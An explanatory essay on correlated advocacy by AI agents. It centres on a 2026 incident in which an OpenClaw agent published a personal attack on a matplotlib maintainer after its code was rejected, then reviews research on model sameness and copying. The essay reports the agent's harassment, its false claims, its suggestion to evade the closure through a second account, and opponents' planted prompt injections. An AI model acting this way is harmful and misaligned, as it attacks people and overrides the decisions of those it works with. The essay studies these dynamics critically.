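# How independently deployed AI agents reinforce each other in public disputes, and whether that is coordination

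## How AI agents come to argue in public threads

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write by predicting what comes next. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can read, post and vote without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and is responsible for it. Since early 2026, some agents have had their own accounts on code-sharing sites and forums, and have used them much as people do, including to complain and take sides in arguments.

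Agents that belong to different people often run on the same few models and start from similar instructions, so several of them can take the same side in a dispute without anyone arranging it. A reader who sees five accounts agree has little evidence to tell whether they represent five separate opinions, one opinion repeated five times, or one person with five accounts. The difference matters because people in a dispute consider how many others are on each side.

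Many of these accounts use OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that lets anyone run an agent on a home computer. The agent sends its text to a model the operator chooses. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a timeline from mid-February 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the default model and reports that more than 180,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the project by late January.

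### From waking to posting

One OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, is unusually well documented. It kept a public blog, and its operator later described the set-up to Scott Shambaugh, a programmer with whom the agent had started a dispute. The operator's account appears in *The Operator Came Forward*, the last of four posts in Shambaugh's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

An agent's model runs only when a timer or a message from its operator starts it. Rathbun's operator told the agent to create its own reminders with cron, the standard Unix scheduler. These reminders prompted it to check for mentions of its name, look for projects, propose code changes and answer replies.

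The agent then reads its own files, because a language model keeps nothing between sessions unless a program saves it. One file holds the persona, a written description of the agent's character, aims and style that it reads before acting. In OpenClaw, this is a plain text file called SOUL.md. Other files hold notes from earlier sessions. Rathbun's SOUL.md included this explanation for the model: "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory."

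The model next reads the thread or feed in the same stream of text as the persona, and anything on the page can sway what it writes. Commenters under Shambaugh's third post reported that some of Rathbun's opponents had tried to exploit this by filling the agent's pages with planted instructions and a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to go on. Shambaugh also tried to influence agents through what they read, but more gently. He explained that he wrote his main reply to Rathbun mostly for future agents that would crawl the page.

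The model receives its persona, its notes and the thread, then writes out what to do next, which may be nothing. An operator can insist on approving each public act at this point. Rathbun's operator instead told the agent to act without asking. When it reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

An agent posts by issuing a command that ordinary software carries out. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) listed the commands it had used in the quarrel to fetch Shambaugh's profile, search his past contributions, publish a blog post, and leave a comment linking to it.

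Last, the agent stores a note. Rathbun's blog partly served this purpose, since the operator had asked for frequent posts to follow the work without getting messages. On 10 February, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) ended with plans to wait for a review, perhaps add tests, and look for more beginner-level tasks. A day later, Rathbun planned to watch whether Shambaugh backed down, consider an appeal to his colleagues, and "document future incidents to build a case for AI contributor rights". If an agent reads a note like that when it next wakes, a single quarrel becomes a standing position. Outsiders can't tell whether Rathbun ever did so, because the only activity records they have are those on GitHub.

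### Who controls which part

Operators have the most say because they choose the model, write or accept the first persona, set the schedule, hand over the accounts and decide whether to approve posts. In a comment on Shambaugh's first post, a developer of Multicorn Shield, a permission tool for agents, described testing its approval step in a simulation of the dispute. She told an OpenClaw agent to write a blog post about the maintainer if the project's rules blocked its code. The tool held the file for her approval, she refused, and the agent stopped. This was a single run by someone with a product to promote, but it shows how easily an operator could have required a person to approve the post.

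Through training, the model developer controls how a model plays the persona it reads and what it declines to write. The developer can also watch for misuse and cut off operators who rent the model over the internet, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the model. Rathbun's operator switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

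The platform decides who may hold an account, how often it may post, which comments readers see first and when a thread closes. In February 2026, Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an account on X, which did not need to be verified.

The makers of the agent software and the agent itself can also shape the agent's persona. The makers write the default persona file that operators start from, and OpenClaw's opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." They also invited the agent to revise the file as it went along, which gave it some control. Rathbun's operator could not say when two of the more combative lines had got into the file, SOUL.md, or who had put them there.

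### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. It is maintained by volunteers and downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. In response, the maintainers adopted a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires any new code to have a person behind it who can show that they understand the change.

Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, had noticed that replacing a slow function might speed things up. He ran the benchmarks, wrote up the idea as issue 31130 and reserved it for newcomers, to give a beginner a small, real task and some help with it. In his second post, he explained that this took him longer than making the change himself would have.

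On 10 February Rathbun opened pull request 31132, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or close. Its first version mechanically replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and failed the automatic tests. The second made nine replacements in four files and passed. The agent advertised a 36 per cent speed-up, a figure from Shambaugh's benchmark.

Shambaugh closed the request with a short note, which DeepakNess reproduced in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*. He wrote that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent, according to its website, and that the issue was for humans. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, explained that reviewers' time is scarce and that the project expects whoever runs an agent to check its code before anyone else has to.

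About half an hour after the closure, the agent posted a comment with a link. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The comment ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The link led to a post of about 1,100 words titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. Rathbun had gone through Shambaugh's record and found that he also contributed speed improvements. It accused him of hypocrisy because his contribution, a 25 per cent improvement, had been accepted, while its own, a 36 per cent improvement, had been closed. It also claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by a machine that could do his work and was guarding "his little fiefdom", and it called the closure discrimination.

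Much of this was wrong. Shambaugh had applied a written project policy, but the post presented this as his personal decision. The speed-up held for only some of the affected calls, and only when the data were large, and the agent had not run its own benchmark. After more testing, the maintainers dropped the idea because the gain was fragile and varied between machines, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

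Shambaugh's reply in the thread was mild. He offered the agent "grace", said that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, and placed responsibility on whoever had deployed it. He also asked AI agents in general to stay out of the ongoing debate among the maintainers and the wider community over matplotlib's AI policy. Unsolicited advocacy from agents, he wrote, was "not a productive contribution to that discussion", and the project would treat it accordingly. The request has the drawback of excluding good arguments along with bad ones, but it spares the maintainers from working out how many independent opinions a group of agents represents.

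Rathbun apologised the same day. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the apology, in which the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line", that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and that it should have asked for clarification. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects. It is unclear why the agent changed its position. It had read many hostile reactions and Shambaugh's answer, and at some point after it reported the bad reception, its operator told it "you should act more professional". Either the reactions or the operator's message could have been enough. Either way, a few lines of new text reversed the agent's public position within a day.

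The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a kind of social experiment to find out whether an AI could help scientific software. The operator said they had guided the agent with replies of five to ten words, and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. According to the SOUL.md file included with the statement, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

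He put the odds that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75 per cent. That figure covers both the possibility that the operator had written a combative persona and the possibility that the agent had drifted into one by editing its own file. He gave 20 per cent to an operator who ordered or approved the post, and 5 per cent to a human pretending to be an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that ran day and night, and that the research and writing went faster than a person could have managed by hand. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can verify the account or the file, and, as Willison pointed out, it is easy to prompt an agent to do such a thing while staying in full control. The odds are one man's estimate, and he was the target, but he has looked at the evidence more closely than anyone else and his figures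 seem about right.

### Who took the agent's side

In his second post, a few days into the affair, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent. This was his impression, and he did not separate human commenters from agents. He noticed that support was generally more common where somebody had linked directly to Rathbun's blog than where readers had started from his own post or the full thread. Votes in the thread fit that pattern. Longterm Wiki counted seven thumbs up and 245 thumbs down on the comment in which Rathbun announced its attack, so under 3 per cent were favourable, although a maintainers' forum is hardly neutral.

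There is very little evidence that other agents joined in on Rathbun's side. Rathbun's post accused Shambaugh of hiding "comments from other bots on the issue". Shambaugh did not dispute this when he later listed the post's factual errors, so such comments may well have existed. But there is no record of what they argued, who ran the agents or whether they supported Rathbun. In his four posts, Shambaugh does not name any other agent that defended Rathbun. The matplotlib dispute is a documented case of one agent campaigning for itself, and citing it as a case of agents ganging up on a maintainer goes beyond the record.

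The evidence of agents and models on the other side is better. Under Shambaugh's first post, a man named Erik published a comment by his OpenClaw agent, Ember, which called Rathbun's behaviour "indefensible" and attributed it to misplaced certainty. Ember made similar criticisms under the second post. Another reader pasted in an assessment from Claude that described Rathbun's post as harassment, and joked that Moltbook had "polluted" Claude's instruction file. A third posted a mock-Marxist denunciation of Rathbun by Google's Gemini, hoping to cheer Shambaugh up.

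Three people, apparently unconnected, each posted a machine-written text condemning the attack. Each person chose what the model read and decided to publish the result on the victim's own blog. Ember, for example, had been reading Shambaugh's article when its human asked for an opinion. Model outputs that favoured Rathbun would have been much less likely to appear on that blog, so the three texts may not show that models tend to agree with each other.

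A defiant comment signed "MJ Rathbun" and full of spelling mistakes also appeared under the first post. At least one reader doubted that the agent had written it, which is reasonable because it sounds nothing like the blog.

### Four ways to end up on one side

Suppose four more agents, each apparently with its own operator, had appeared under pull request 31132 and argued for merging it. The neutral name for this is correlated advocacy, which means several agents argue for the same position more often than independent voices would, whatever the cause. Each would also have engaged in amplification, which is any act that makes another account's position more visible or seem better supported, such as a reply, vote, re-share or citation. Even unsympathetic posts can amplify an argument, as Shambaugh's did when they carried Rathbun's argument to far more readers than its blog could have reached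 alone.

Four different things could have brought the agents there.

The agents might have had a shared starting point, meaning that they already agreed before encountering each other because their models, personas or sources are alike. Every new OpenClaw agent starts with a default persona that includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful. Models are also trained on many human complaints about gatekeeping. Four agents with that background could each see the closure as an injustice, even without seeing the other agents' comments.

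An agent is copying when it adopts a position, wording or target because it saw it in others' posts. For example, an agent that joins later reads Rathbun's post, repeats "judge the code, not the coder", and attacks Shambaugh personally when it might otherwise have questioned the policy. This agreement would not occur without the earlier comments.

In tacit coordination, agents work towards a common result by adjusting to each other's expected or observed behaviour, without exchanging plans. One agent sees that Rathbun has already made the case on speed, so it argues on fairness. Another sees that the case has been made twice, so it only votes. Unlike copying, which makes accounts more alike, tacit coordination can lead agents to do quite different things that fit together.

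Central direction is one operator or sponsor steering many accounts. Shambaugh warned in his second post that one person with a hundred agents could go after thousands of people, though he saw little difference between that threat and the threat from poorly supervised agents that rewrite their own goals. In his own case, according to Longterm Wiki, Rathbun suggested that the request could be closed and reopened from a different account, which would have been central direction on a small scale, with one operator using two accounts in the thread.

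These causes are easy to confuse from outside. Readers commenting on Shambaugh's third post worked out that the agent had taken its name from Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crabs, and one wondered whether somebody was running a cluster of agents named after crustacean experts. Nobody has shown that such a cluster exists. If it did, it would look centrally directed, but the names could equally come from a shared starting point. The same reader had noted that OpenClaw's branding is all crabs and lobsters, so a bot without such a reference would be unusual.

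The causes also combine. A sponsor can start five agents and rely on other agents to copy them, and agents that start out similar presumably pick up each other's phrases faster.

Two older terms describe similar campaigns by human accounts. Astroturfing is a sponsored campaign disguised as the spontaneous opinion of unconnected people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the platforms' term for accounts that work together while deceiving others about who they are or who runs them. Both involve deception and are most readily explained by central direction. But accounts that share a starting point or copy each other can fill a thread with the same comments without anyone intending to mislead. Rathbun on its own fits neither term. Its operator stayed hidden, but it was a single account, and when someone on GitHub asked whether it was human, it answered that it was an AI.

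## Why separate agents start from the same position

The four imaginary agents might take the same side on pull request 31132 even if each wrote its comment before reading the others'. Their agreement would then come from their models, their instructions, the pages they looked up or the people who sent them there.

### Many agents on one model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how likely it is to write any given next word. A developer serves the same weights to every customer, so two agents on Claude Opus 4.5 are two runs of one program, even if their operators have never heard of each other. The runs differ because the software picks each word partly at random. But if the model strongly favors one side of a dispute, most runs will take that side. If an agent on that model would defend a rejected contributor nine times in ten, four such agents will all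 defend the contributor about two times in three.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), a report on experiments with groups of Claude agents, calls individual agents "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would do many different things. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them created a code branch, a separate line of work, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writers' workshop that gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

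The branch name and the story title are the better evidence here. Agents that start together have little to read yet, and agents in separate runs can't read each other at all. The agents with the ray tracers could talk among themselves, so some of them may have copied. (In Anthropic's pricing experiment the agents could see each other's prices, which makes it a different kind of case.)

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because their different backgrounds will give them different contexts and they presumably "won't all be Claudes". It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Nobody has reason to care about a branch name, so the experiment doesn't show how alike the agents would be on something people argue over.

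In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of sameness on a larger scale. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and compared the lists, with similar texts scoring close to 1. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

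### Different developers, similar models

Even models from different companies tend to give similar answers. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these figures rest on a poor comparison, because answers to unrelated requests are bound to look different. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register. Some of it remains unexplained,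 since pairs in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so the models may be no more repetitive than people here. That comparison matters more for the claim that AI is narrowing human culture than for a reader of a thread, who wants to know whether a second agent adds anything to the first. If both agents use the river metaphor because people always have, the second doesn't add much.

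Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner measurement because they have an answer key. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. So in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

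Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, underlying architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99 per cent of the questions that both missed. Twenty models also tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction when they scored résumés against job descriptions, a task closer to judging a contribution.

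Newer models seem to be even more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models pick out of web documents with what people had highlighted in the same documents for their own purposes. On their scale, the human level of agreement is about 0.04. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. An agent in a long thread has to choose which remarks to answer, so agents that select text this similarly would tend to answer the same ones.

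Jiang and colleagues could not establish why different companies' models converge, but suggested shared data or training on other models' output. Another possible cause is training towards approved behaviour. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character they should have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be mindful of its influence on the many people it talks to, and to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views". That may make Claude agents less pushy, but it can't make them disagree with each other, because every copy has had the same training.

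### What happens on contested questions

Political questions are more like public disputes than metaphors or exam questions are. The models agree on some political questions and disagree on others.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in to help voters choose. All 66 fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's centre, and neither country of origin nor openness of the weights predicted where a model fell. On a score that allows for partial agreement, the leading models from 19 families averaged 92.3 per cent agreement with each other, compared with 88.6 per cent among politicians within a single party.

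He then gave nine models the official summaries for 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. One refused nearly everything. The other eight matched the public's decisions at rates ranging from 60 per cent for xAI's Grok to 98 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally. A direct comparison with the questionnaire is complicated because it had four answer options and the referendums had two, and eight models is a small sample. Even so, models that had answered questions of principle in nearly the same way disagreed on actual bills.

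Smaller comparisons are consistent with this. According to *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same stance on every issue, while no other pair of models matched completely. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which put models through political role-play, the models all agreed on free speech but were more divided on most other topics.

A dispute like the one at matplotlib raises both kinds of question. Agents on different models could easily agree on a matter of principle, such as whether a project should judge code by its author. They might well split over whether to merge nine replacements for a fragile gain in speed, which is a concrete decision with costs. This is an inference from Swiss politics, and nobody seems to have tested it on disputes about code.

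### Personas

OpenClaw's default persona instructs the agent to have opinions. It also includes the line "earn trust through competence", as quoted in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *Is this machine playing?* (2026) prints a stronger version that researchers modelled on it, which includes the words "You have opinions now. Strong ones." and an instruction to stop hedging.

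These lines can produce agreement between agents even though they don't specify a side. Without them, a model with a slight lean will often present both cases and stop. If told to commit, it follows its lean, which every other agent on that model shares. *PoliticsBench* offers some support, since its models were noncommittal on many topics and the role-play made them somewhat less neutral.

Agents can also share instructions beyond the persona. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents join Moltbook by installing the same file, which instructs them to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The checklist includes looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. It affects when agents show up more than what they argue, but a burst of agents arriving within the same half hour can look arranged even if only the timer caused it.

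Operators can write their own personas, which may make their agents' opinions more varied. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested seven models on 100 questions from real users that invite value judgments, using 20 personas at increasing levels of detail. A single sentence giving an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in the spread of opinions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably widen the spread, and on three of the seven models it narrowed it. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, had almost no effect, and the same was true of telling the model to consider diverse perspectives.

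Using more personas increased the variety of opinions more than describing each persona in greater detail. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, between 59 and 82 per cent of the kinds of opinion found in one group had no close match in another. Some of that difference is noise, since two random halves of the same answers differ by about 30 per cent on this measure. So a hundred operators who each write a page describing an opinionated coding assistant may add less variety than a hundred who each name a different job.

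Yao measured how far apart the opinions were, which doesn't show whether the votes would differ, since a teacher and a shopkeeper can give quite different reasons for merging the same code. If a persona changes the reasons but not the verdict, readers are worse off, because the comments no longer look like repeats. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar with metaphors. Telling models to write as a startling poet made the answers considerably less alike on the similarity measures, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

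Researchers who want a balanced argument from one model can assign the sides themselves. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), 25 agents running on a single model discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections. Each agent gets a role and a starting stance, with 12 on each side and one neutral. In a public thread, nobody assigns agents stances to balance the discussion.

A platform can't easily check any of this. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that agents on Moltbook run on various models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and that their persona files stay on their operators' machines, where the site can't access them.

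### The same pages and the same sort of operator

Agents also agree because they read the same things. Agents that research a dispute before commenting will probably run the same obvious search. If the top result is Rathbun's blog post, they all start from its version of events. Shambaugh's impression was that support for the agent was more common where someone had linked directly to that blog. This suggests that the first page a commenter reads can matter, at least in a mixed crowd of commenters.

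Reading the same material is not enough by itself to make agents agree. The models in Barmettler's referendum test all worked from the same official text and still disagreed. Giving them more of that text, up to the full arguments on both sides, rarely changed a vote. Each model gave the same answer across the three levels of detail 81 to 96 per cent of the time. A blog post by one party to the dispute could well sway agents more than a government booklet, which is meant to be fair.

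The positions agents take also depend on who chooses to deploy them. People who point coding agents at open-source projects mostly think agents should contribute to them, and people who think agents should stay out don't send one to argue the point. In a thread about whether to accept AI contributions, the agents present would therefore lean toward accepting them even if every model were neutral. No study seems to have measured this self-selection for agents, and it is the hardest of these causes to see from outside because nothing in the text or the software reveals it.

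### How many voices twenty agents are worth

Statisticians have a standard way to discount votes that are not independent. A vote for counts as 1 and a vote against counts as 0. The average correlation between two agents' votes over many disputes is called ρ (rho). It is 0 if one agent's vote doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the two always vote alike. The usual derivation of this discount assumes every pair of agents has the same correlation.

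Independent votes are useful because individual quirks cancel out when one averages them. If each agent votes in favour with probability p, the average of n independent votes has a variance, a measure of how much it bounces around, of p(1−p)/n. Correlated quirks cancel less. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) works through the algebra: each pair of votes adds a shared term, and the variance becomes p(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ]/n. The effective number of voices is the number of independent votes that would bounce around just as much:

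effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Twenty agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6 independent people.

Adding more agents barely increases the formula's result. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives 1/(ρ + (1−ρ)/n). As n grows, (1−ρ)/n shrinks toward zero, so the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. For ρ = 0.6, that limit is about 1.67, however many agents there are.

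| Agents | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The value 0.6 is an illustration, but measured values are not far off. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per pair. The correlation between the models' mistakes averaged 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made them slightly more alike. Keeping one model per family didn't help, since the three most closely matched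 pairs each combined models from different companies.

People also share starting points. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators on the same kinds of task were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. His models had no personas and were not arguing with anyone. Agents running on a single model with near-identical persona files could easily be more correlated than his nine models, but no one has measured that correlation in a live thread.

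The assumption of equal correlation matters when a crowd is mixed. Suppose ten agents are copies of each other and ten other commenters are fully independent. The average correlation is about 0.24 and the formula gives 3.6 voices, but there are eleven separate opinions. The formula is right for a raw vote count, which the ten copies dominate. A reader who knew which accounts were copies could count them as one and recover all eleven opinions.

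Two crowds with the same ρ can also behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all give one common answer some of the time and vote independently otherwise. With 20 agents and ρ = 0.6, they would all give the same answer in 60 per cent of disputes and vote independently in the rest. A split of 14 to 6 could then only come from independent voting, so it would deserve far more weight than 1.6 voices, while a unanimous thread would deserve about the weight of one voice.

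### Perhaps they agree because they are right

If twenty agents all say that 17 is a prime number, their answers are perfectly correlated, but they are also correct, so their agreement is no reason to criticize them.

This objection is partly about how to measure ρ. Even independent voters tend to agree on questions with clear answers, which inflates the correlation between their raw votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a ρ of about 0.52 for five models, which would make them worth 1.6 independent votes. But some of that agreement must come from packages that obviously do or don't contain cryptography. When a question has a right answer, ρ should measure the correlation between mistakes, as in Kohli's experiment.

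In his results, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time. When at least one model differed, the panel's majority answer matched only 63.1 per cent of the time. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but they were still wrong on 9.1 per cent of the items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality as the models would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

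Suppose each agent is right about 70 per cent of disputes, and a reader starts out undecided. If twenty agents judged independently and all took the same side, that side would be about 23 million times more likely to be right than wrong. If the twenty always gave the same answer as each other, the odds would be 7 to 3, the same as for a single agent. Correlation therefore lowers the confidence the reader should have in the agents' side from near certainty to 70 per cent, but it gives no reason to think the agents are wrong.

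Ember, Claude and Gemini, for example, may have all produced texts condemning Rathbun's attack because companies train their models to dislike harassment. If so, the three texts count for little more than one. They were also right, which anyone could check against the project's written policy without counting how many agents agreed. Some disputes are about what a project ought to value, and there is no such policy to check. In those disputes, people use the number of supporters to judge how many people hold a view. Twenty agents that start from the same position are a poor guide to that, even when their argument is good.

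## How agents copy what is already in the thread

Agents that share a starting point would agree even if they never saw each other's comments, but in a real thread they do see them, and each comment can change what the next agent writes. The most detailed evidence of this comes from a small public wiki where AI agents from OpenAI's test runs left notes for one another in June 2026. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the wiki's complete edit log to work out what each agent could see just before it wrote.

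### The wiki agents

Each agent picked its own username, or handle. The main analysis covers 1,201 handles and their 5,929 edits. A typical handle was active for about two hours. The agents remembered nothing from earlier runs, so anything one agent picked up from another had to come from the wiki. They could look at the page they were editing and at a feed of the latest edits across the whole wiki, newest first.

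All these agents belonged to one company, so they were less independent than agents with different operators. But nobody had asked them to cooperate, and like anyone who joins a forum, they had to choose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word a message.

De Marzo and colleagues compared each page's share of the last 100 lines of the feed with its chance of being the page an agent chose next. The two were nearly proportional, with a slope of 0.87, so a page with a fifth of the lines got about a fifth of the choices. Current visibility mattered far more than past popularity. Among pages with a similar number of earlier writers, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Having a few earlier writers only roughly doubled a page's chance when compared with pages that had a similar number of lines, and having fifty added nothing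 more.

The agents built their handles from words such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If six of the last thirty handles contained "Scout", about one in five newcomers used it too. In predicting a new handle, the last thirty had a weight of 0.83, while the thirty before them had a weight of only 0.19.

To study wording, the researchers tracked 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of questions. They compared an agent's first use of a form with that form's share of the uses already on the page. The slope of this relationship was 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits such as capital letters, and 0.79 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon". In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses across the wiki. Agents chose the form more common on the page 72 per cent of the time.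 If this carries over to forums, an agent that joins a thread will copy the wording of that thread more than the wording used on the rest of the site.

The study shows that visible text predicts what agents wrote, but it can't show that they had read it, because nobody logged which pages they opened. Agents on the same page were also usually working on the same question, so some of the apparent copying could be words they all took from the question. For instance, "OECD" was common in handles on 20 June, and the OECD was also a source of test questions. This explanation works less well for terms coined on the wiki, which had the steepest slope.

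### A rule for copying

De Marzo and colleagues summarised the wording results in one equation. If two forms, A and B, compete for the same job, the chance that an agent writes A is

P(A|ρ) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A in the text the agent can see, not the correlation in the formula for the effective number of voices. μA and μB are called floors. The agent writes A out of habit with probability μA and B with probability μB, regardless of the text it sees. The rest of the time it copies a visible example at random, which gives A with probability ρ.

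Agents used each form at some minimum rate, or floor, even when the page contained only the alternative. Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" in lower case still wrote it in capitals 14 per cent of the time. On average, the two floors added up to 0.09 for coined terms, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits.

A small calculation shows how long a first impression lasts under this rule. Suppose the two floors are equal and add up to s. Everyone starts by writing A, and each round of agents replaces all the visible text. In the first round, the share of A falls from 1 to 1 − s/2. After that, every round multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − s, so after t rounds the average share of A is

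½ + ½(1 − s)^t

| Rounds | Coined terms (s = 0.09) | Near-synonyms (s = 0.23) | Typographic habits (s = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After a unanimous start and ten complete turnovers, a coined term still has a share of just under 0.70, while a typographic habit has about 0.52, which is hard to distinguish from no influence.

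Most threads keep their old comments, so early posts influence later ones for longer. If one comment opens the thread with A and every comment stays visible, the same rule gives A an average share of 0.84 after 100 comments when the floors add up to 0.09, and 0.65 when they add up to 0.28.

If the floors are unequal, the share of A drifts towards μA/(μA + μB), wherever it began. When habit favors A four to one, that share ends up near 80 per cent, even if the first ten comments all used B. Early posts affect only the mix along the way. When the floors are close to zero, the drift is so slow that the thread may well close before the share gets there, so early posts matter most where models have no habit of their own.

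Models enter a dispute with many habitual responses to general principles such as fairness, but none to something just introduced in the thread, such as a nickname for a rule, an accusation against a named person or a statistic. For example, a second agent would have had no estimate of its own to compare with Rathbun's 36 per cent speed-up, so it would probably have repeated the number unless it ran a benchmark.

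That example goes beyond what the study showed. The study measured page choice, names and wording, not stances in a dispute, and the wiki agents had nothing to argue about. An agent can write "R4" because everyone else does without agreeing with them. The evidence on opinions comes from experiments.

### Following a majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) gave groups of agents two meaningless options. Each agent started with one of the options at random. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of everyone else's current choices and asked it to choose again, until each had done so about ten times. In groups of 50, agents on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Agents on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. These are old models, but among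 them the more capable ones followed the majority more closely.

The researchers fitted the choices with a curve that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. The chance that an agent picks the first option is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

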